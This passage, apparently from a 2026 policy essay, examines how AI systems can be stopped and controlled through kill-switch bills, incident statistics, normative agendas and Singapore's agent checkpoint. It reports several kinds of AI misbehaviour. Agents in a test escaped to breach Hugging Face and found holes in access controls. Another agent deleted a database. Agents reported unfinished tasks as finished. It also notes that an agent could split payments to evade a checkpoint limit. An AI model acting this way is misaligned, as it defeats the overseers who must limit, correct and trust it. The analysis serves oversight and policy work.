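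His simplest case is an escalator. Anyone can see the danger and press the button, and stopping is usually safe, but people can still fail to act. In February 2026 a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

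An oil refinery or other process plant holds material at high temperature and pressure, so a sudden halt can cause the explosion or leak it was meant to prevent. Trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. The person who notices the danger may not be an operator, and in most American plants workers who fear for their lives have a right to refuse the work but not to stop the process. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge order one.

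Stopping one train on a railway puts the next one at risk. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rails to warn the following driver. On modern trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations sends a message to the driver, who may decide to continue to the next platform. In 2013 passengers on a smoke-filled train at Holland Park, in London, pulled the alarm, saw no response and climbed out onto the track. Nobody had told them that the alarm had worked as designed. The main difficulty in stopping a refinery is doing the steps in the right order, while on a railway it is coordinating people who each know only part of the situation. Perez does not claim that a railway is always harder to stop.

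Suppose an AI agent starts ordering stock that the retailer using it does not need. The developer can cut off the model, the retailer can cancel the agent's passwords, and the cloud company can shut down the program that runs it. None of these steps cancels the orders that suppliers have already accepted, and a task the agent scheduled on another service may still run. A supplier may be the first to notice the problem but has no authority over the agent. A sufficiently capable system might also resist being stopped.

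Perez also draws a more encouraging distinction between a language model and the program that acts on its output. The model only produces text, including requests to send an email or delete a file, and an ordinary program carries them out. Someone who controls that program can block its actions by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. A target can defend itself this way without the developer's help, as Hugging Face did in July, but only if it knows which passwords and connections the agent is using.

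### What 1,400 incidents can and cannot prove

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. He set aside 80 of 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026 to develop his coding rules, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the other 1,400. They first judged whether AI was central to the harm, which left 1,213 incidents. For each of these, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had written after looking at a preview of 200 incidents, and he personally decided cases involving agents or physical harm.

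In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, companies or other private institutions stopped it 76 times, government agencies 58 times and courts 41 times, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off 34 times. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it only 32 times.

In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, somebody had a means of stopping the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez sorted these by whether the missing element was legal or institutional authority, or technology that somebody would have had to build:

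| Type of harm | Missing authority | Missing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| Total | 506 | 126 |

COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is an example of missing authority. American courts kept using it after journalists had documented its racial skew, and no institution was responsible for suspending it. A security robot that ran into a small child in a shopping mall in 2016, because it could not recognise the danger in time, is an example of missing technology. The physical category also includes chatbots, which accounted for 18 of its 51 technical gaps, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

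These figures are more reliable for some questions than for others. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. For feasibility, Perez reports a kappa of 0.32, which is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. This implies that the models would have agreed about 41 per cent of the time by chance, because (0.60 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) is about 0.32. The models could also agree on a wrong answer, since both used the same news reports. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or serious, and changed five.

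The finding that most reported harms run their course still holds if the disputed cases are resolved differently, which would raise the share from 80 to about 86 per cent. The share for all AI failures is probably lower, because a stop that prevents an accident seldom makes the news. The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. It excludes the mall's decision to take its robots out of service within days, because the harm was already complete, but includes Uber's suspension of testing after Elaine Herzberg's death.

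The conclusion that law is usually the missing element is much weaker. Perez has no measure of how often the two models agreed on it. He also had them classify harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps, although he recognises in his coding rules that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. This classification rule matters most for informational harms, which make up 236 of the 506 legal gaps. The result would reverse if 191 of the 506 were technical gaps instead, and Perez acknowledges that the finding depends heavily on the rule. Having lawyers recode a random sample would help to settle the matter.

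The study has the least evidence on AI agents. Among systems that Perez classed as acting with little supervision, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases, but most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots. Only six involved software agents, so even if all five cases with a legal gap did too, there would be only eleven. Perez found that people stopped the more autonomous systems in 32 per cent of incidents and the least autonomous in 18 per cent. He does not know whether the more autonomous systems were more dangerous or just made people more nervous.

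### Stop clauses in Europe, Korea and the United States

Perez also examined forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding duties about stopping a system, and none fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again. Aviation offers an example of the missing conditions for restarting. After the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 following two crashes, it specified the corrections that each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

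The EU's AI Act goes further than most laws on stopping AI systems. Article 14 requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar, and Article 26 requires the deployer to suspend a system it has reason to think is dangerous. Neither duty is in force yet. The Act does not specify who else may order a halt, on what evidence, or when operation may resume. Korea's law on "intelligent informatization" provides for an emergency shutdown only when a government agency requests one.

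The most detailed proposal in the United States is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would order the company to act, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would not have its own switch.

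Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power to stop AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower in one respect, because the Secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and inspectors would check that it had obeyed the order. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

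The bill answers several of Perez's questions, but it has no rule for when a system may be switched back on. It also covers the events of 2026 poorly. Its list of incidents does not include people getting around a model's safeguards, so the bill probably would not have covered the June order. The definition also excludes "structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they reached someone else's computers, but the bill covers only systems offered to others.

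By late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. If it does not, he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Before the elections, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). His September accord with AI companies is voluntary, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

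Two other bills divide the power differently. The FRONTIER Act, also from July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a switch but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track his bill. That required every senator's consent, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected.

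### Mistaken, harmful and political stops

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the department then issued a second ban with the same effect. Perez cites an estimate of about 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast. An unnecessary five-second trading pause costs little because trading restarts automatically, but an AI shutdown with no set end can keep costing money long after the danger has passed.

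The wrong person may also stop an AI system. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Letting anyone stop a system, as with an escalator, is safe only if stopping it does little damage.

Paul's objection concerned the people who depend on AI. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that he asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's bill would not require that of a small medical company, which would fall below its revenue threshold. But the company's product may run on a large developer's model, so a shutdown could still affect the company and its users. The bill addresses this by requiring the Secretary to consider both the risk to critical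 infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving users to an earlier version. In June, Anthropic's customers could turn to its other models, but that would be harder for a hospital that had tested its software on only one.

A power to switch off a company's main product can also be used to punish it. The June directive gave no specific reasons, and it came less than four months after the Defense Secretary had ordered officials to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That does not prove retaliation, but secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel. Lieu's bill would require a report to Congress and let the company challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A company that petitioned the Secretary at the 48-hour deadline could wait five more days for an answer, and silence would count as refusal. The trigger "a goal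 that is not intended" is also loose enough to cover many ordinary malfunctions, though the order would have to be proportionate.

Kennedy's approach avoids political misuse by leaving the decision to the company, but the company loses revenue whenever it stops its own product. Government control seems the better choice for the gravest cases, if officials must publish their evidence and a court can review it within days. Lieu's bill requires less than this and would leave export controls unchanged, so a government that wanted to avoid the bill's conditions could send another letter like the one of 12 June.

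## Setting an AI agent's limits in advance

Being able to stop an AI agent helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, and nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database. People can instead decide before the agent starts what it is for, what it may do and when it must contact them. Supporters of this approach have to explain how someone who isn't watching can still be in control, and they usually start from the idea of meaningful human control.

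### Tracking and tracing

Liu and Xu trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Diplomats began using it the following year in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, but governments still have not agreed on a definition. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

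A system meets the tracking condition if it would have behaved differently had the relevant human reasons been different. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and can appropriately be held responsible for it. Neither condition requires anyone to monitor the system while it runs. A thermostat tracks its owner's wish for a warm room even when the house is empty, because the boiler would behave differently if the owner had chosen a different setting.

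A system can track an immediate reason and still miss the larger purpose. Baum and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work on self-driving cars. A car may respond perfectly to each reason to brake, merge or give way without following the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. It might take an icy mountain road because that is the fastest route, and handle every bend correctly. If it would have taken the same road for a driver in a hurry, it was not tracking the first driver's plan.

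The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should respond to good reasons for acting, not simply to whatever motivates its user. An agent that helps a manager take revenge on a colleague responds to the manager's motives, but this is not what people want from meaningful control.

### Writing an agenda for the secretary agent

Baum and colleagues think approving single actions or watching for patterns mostly deals with immediate reasons. In anticipatory oversight, the person delegating the work writes down her larger purposes and commitments in a "normative agenda". The agent works within this agenda, and she then inspects the agent's actions and revises the agenda for the next round. Their worked example is again the Secretary Agent, which manages a research leader's messages and appointments.

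An agenda sets out what the agent should achieve, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must call her. Hers might include these rules:

- Decline unsolicited requests from the media.
- Decline a meeting if the time is already taken.
- Ask her before replying to anything about a contract.

She does not have to invent every limit herself. Her university's confidentiality policy applies to her as a member of staff, and she owes her students time as their supervisor, so an agent could start with defaults for these roles. According to Baum and colleagues, the roles also help with Veluwenkamp's question, because they determine which good reasons are hers to act on.

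Writing the agenda is not enough to make the agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to such instructions, build restrictions into the program around the model, or put barriers outside that program, for instance by denying the agent access to unpublished manuscripts.

If an old collaborator who also works as a journalist asks for an interview, the first rule requires the agent to decline, although she would want to talk to him. She could add an exception, but other unusual cases will come up. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agenda to contain reasons as well as rules. If the agenda includes the reason for the first rule, which is to protect her time from strangers, the agent has grounds to ask her before declining.

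Other problems show up only in the totals. Suppose 40 people, 10 of them students, ask for meetings in a week, and the agent declines 12 requests. At equal rates, it would decline 3 students. But students tend to ask at short notice, when the good times are taken, so it declines 8. The agent follows the second rule every time, yet it turns away most of the students, whom she has a duty to teach. When she sees the totals, she can reserve two hours a week for students and tell the agent to alert her if it declines more than a third of any group's requests.

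Inspection can easily miss such patterns. In another of their examples, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to six people, each time for a plausible reason, until confidential work has spread further than she would allow. At 48 messages an hour, the agent would handle 1,920 in a 40-hour week. If she read 100 of them at random, she would have a 73 per cent chance of seeing none of the six. A search for messages with manuscripts attached would find all six, but she would have to think of running it.

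### Answering for harm without being to blame

Suppose a student misses a deadline because he could not get a meeting. Baum and colleagues hold that the research leader is answerable to him, meaning that he can demand an explanation and she owes him one. She might show that the agenda was sound, that the harm lay outside her duties, or that she had a good excuse for an inadequate agenda. Otherwise, she owes him an apology.

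The research leader may owe an explanation for what happened, but blaming her is appropriate only if she can neither justify nor excuse it. Legal liability is a separate question, usually about payment or punishment. She may owe no money, while a developer that is strictly liable for a defective agent may have to pay without justifying its choices. Baum and colleagues do not settle who should compensate the victim.

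They call this form of responsibility strict moral answerability because it does not depend on fault. She must answer even if she wrote a good agenda, inspected the agent's work carefully and could not have foreseen the harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that someone who could not have foreseen a harm had no chance to respond to the reasons against causing it, and so has nothing to answer for. Maximilian Kiener, one of the paper's authors, replies that she had an earlier chance, when she could have taken precautions against that type of harm. His reply limits her answerability to harms that her role requires her to guard against.

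If the agent ignored a sound agenda, its provider is answerable too. Baum and colleagues argue that each party is then fully answerable, so neither can claim only half the responsibility by pointing to the other. They therefore expect an abundance of answerable people in cases where other philosophers see a responsibility gap.

Under this account, the student is entitled to a reply even if his supervisor cannot reconstruct why the agent declined his requests, but "I don't know" will not help him much. He may also be afraid to challenge the person who supervises his degree. Baum and colleagues accept that people affected by an agent need recognised standing and resources to contest what it does, and that their account cannot supply these.

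### Advance control directives for weapons

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) suggests that commanders prepare "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons, modelled on the advance care directives in which people state what medical treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. A commander who cannot follow a weapon while it operates would likewise make the important decisions beforehand.

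Devitt considers systems that are too slow for people as well as those that are too fast. An underwater drone may cross empty ocean for weeks, and nobody can stay attentive for that long. She proposes that commanders use simulation to slow down a cyber defence system and work through each decision, and to speed up the drone's voyage so that its decisions arrive at a pace they can follow. For swarms, they would study the results of many simulated runs. They would sign a directive only after learning from the simulations how the system behaves, and would then be accountable for using it.

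The medical comparison has weaknesses. Patients make decisions about their own bodies, while a commander's directive affects people who never agreed to it. A doctor can also recognise when a directive does not fit the situation. Even in medicine, written instructions convey a person's wishes poorly. In a 2001 randomised trial with 401 older patients, Peter Ditto and colleagues found that the relatives and others whom patients had chosen to decide for them predicted the patients' wishes no better after reading their directives. Devitt's simulations would give commanders much more practice than a patient gets from filling in a form, but she leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns.

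### Singapore's checkpoint for financial agents

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has helped develop a more practical version. On 3 July 2026 it published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a white paper written with banks and financial technology companies. According to Fintech News Singapore, the paper covers agents that can take actions themselves, such as starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications.

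Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. The agent submits a record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. The checkpoint then works as follows:

1. It confirms that the agent is on the institution's register.
2. It compares the proposed action with a rulebook drawn from regulations, company policies, product rules and the customer's own instructions.
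3. It chooses one of four outcomes: deny the action, escalate it, execute it automatically or observe it.
4. It records the decision in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers up to $10,000 at a time. The checkpoint would allow a $4,000 payment to a known supplier, refer one for $40,000 to a person, and refuse a payment to an unknown account. Because the checkpoint is software, it can keep up with the agent. People still have to handle the referrals, but the company can estimate that work in advance. If agents propose 100,000 actions a day and the checkpoint refers 1 per cent of them, at three minutes each, the company needs 50 hours of staff time a day.

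An adaptable agent could get around a limit on single payments by splitting $40,000 into five payments of $8,000. A daily limit for each supplier would prevent that, if someone had thought to set one. SAFR's method suits limits on what an agent may do and rules about when to call a person, but it is harder to apply to a commitment such as looking after students. The agent also supplies the recorded reason for each action, so the log can show what the agent declared but can't prove why it acted.

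The checkpoint protects an account only if every action has to pass through it. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* reports that in November 2026 MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers not to give agents their bank login details. A bank that sees a login from an agent cannot tell whether the agent is acting within the customer's instructions. MAS is planning a "know your agent" protocol to tell banks who an agent represents and what it may do. Chia also asked who is responsible when an agent exceeds its instructions. Better identification of agents would give investigators evidence but would not settle that question.

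SAFR is not binding, and Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will require. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has since released free software that implements SAFR for firms to experiment with. Rajah & Tann Asia lists uses in payments, wealth management and work with clients, but gives no figures on how many harmful actions the checkpoint has stopped.

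### What rules written beforehand can miss

One objection is that an adaptable agent may do something nobody thought to forbid. Ravi Menon, former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), said in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (The Business Times, 2026) that agents "do not always know when an instruction no longer makes sense". Baum and colleagues reply that an agenda need not be complete. It includes reasons the agent can apply in cases the rules don't cover, and triggers that call in a person when something new happens. Each inspection improves it.

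That works for the secretary agent because most of its mistakes are small and she can correct them next week. It is much less reassuring if the first mistake is a disaster. A trigger is also unreliable if the agent has to pull it, since an agent may carry on despite its own doubts, as one did in the attack on Hugging Face. Baum and colleagues would put some triggers outside the agent for this reason. But their account of responsibility is limited to one person overseeing one or more agents, so it does not cover a company whose hundreds of agents worked together.

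Menon proposes a simpler limit for severe harms, which is that an agent should never have standing access that would let it do damage it cannot undo. People can apply this limit without predicting how the agent might cause the damage, but they have to know what access it actually has, and PocketOS did not know this.

Revision can also be too slow. An agent that misreads a rule may repeat the mistake hundreds of times before a weekly inspection. The MongoDB executive who wrote in The Business Times about measuring oversight says that people at banks change the rules much more slowly than their agents act. When he asked one bank's leaders whether they could update an agent's instructions immediately in response to events, they said this was difficult and needed more analysis.

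Another objection is that the paperwork may create an illusion of control. An organisation can write an agenda, schedule inspections and file the records without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues concede that their account does not rule this out. They argue that it makes the illusion easier to detect, because an outsider can ask whether the agenda contains real reasons and whether anyone checks the agent's overall behaviour against it. They also insist on answerability regardless of fault, so no one can escape it by completing the paperwork.

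The definition of tracking suggests a more direct test. In a simulated mailbox, the research leader could remove the confidentiality rule and see whether the agent forwards more manuscripts. If nothing changes, the rule was probably having no effect in those situations. Baum and colleagues recommend trying out draft agendas in simulations. Such a test is better evidence of control than a signed document, though it covers only the situations somebody includes.

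Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal changes where luck matters but does not remove it. Two research leaders might write the same agenda, but only one might have a student who asks for help at the last minute. Both leaders must be ready to answer for what their agents do, and bad luck alone does not make either blameworthy. In practice, people will usually demand an explanation only from the unlucky one, unless somebody also inspects agendas that have not yet led to harm.

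The proposal also demands a lot of the person in charge, who has to keep reading records and revising the agenda. The technology may not be ready either. Baum and colleagues require an agenda that preserves reasons, records that a person can read, and revisions that take effect promptly. They cite a 2026 study that found eleven kinds of failure in agents, including reporting unfinished tasks as finished. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight but cannot yet support it, people should postpone using them.

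### Ordinary engineering controls

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic about existing methods. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can control AI without approving every action or trusting that a model has good values. Engineers already control complex systems with methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and designs that fall back to a safe state or make actions reversible. They can also follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

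Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. A very capable agent cannot empty a bank account it has no access to, so people can limit the harm without matching the agent's speed or intelligence. They also expect companies to have commercial reasons for keeping control, since a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be useful. They still see a role for regulation, and they expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

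Much of this agrees with Baum and colleagues, who also rely on barriers outside the agent. The evidence for these controls is fairly good, since a narrower access token would have saved PocketOS's database and OpenAI's monitor might have caught its agents in time. But OpenAI had not run that monitor on the tests, so commercial incentives are not enough to make companies use the controls they have. A more serious doubt is whether the controls can contain agents that actively look for holes in them. OpenAI's agents found some, so they could get more access than least privilege was meant to allow.

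### Decisions that people should keep

Others think some decisions should stay with people however good the limits are. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and two colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Liu and Xu would let AI handle routine tasks alone, require human supervision for moderate risks, and let AI only support people in the most serious decisions, such as those about autonomous weapons. Both views are based mainly on risk, so better agents and limits could eventually weaken them.

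The philosopher Peter Asaro's argument about killing does not depend on risk in the same way. In a 2012 passage that Devitt quotes, he requires that the person who verifies a target and starts an attack have enough time to deliberate, be well informed and be accountable. Devitt's directives are an attempt to move that deliberation earlier. This seems reasonable for a system that shoots down missiles, because a commander can decide in advance that every incoming missile is a target. It is much less convincing for an attack on a particular person, because a commander can decide in advance what kind of person is a lawful target but cannot consider in advance whether that person is one, or is trying to surrender.

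Some civilian decisions are similar. The research leader may let an agent book meetings with a student, since she can rebook any that it wrongly declines. But if she is deciding whether to stop supervising him, he can reasonably expect her to consider his case herself, even if an agent applying her rules would reach the same result.
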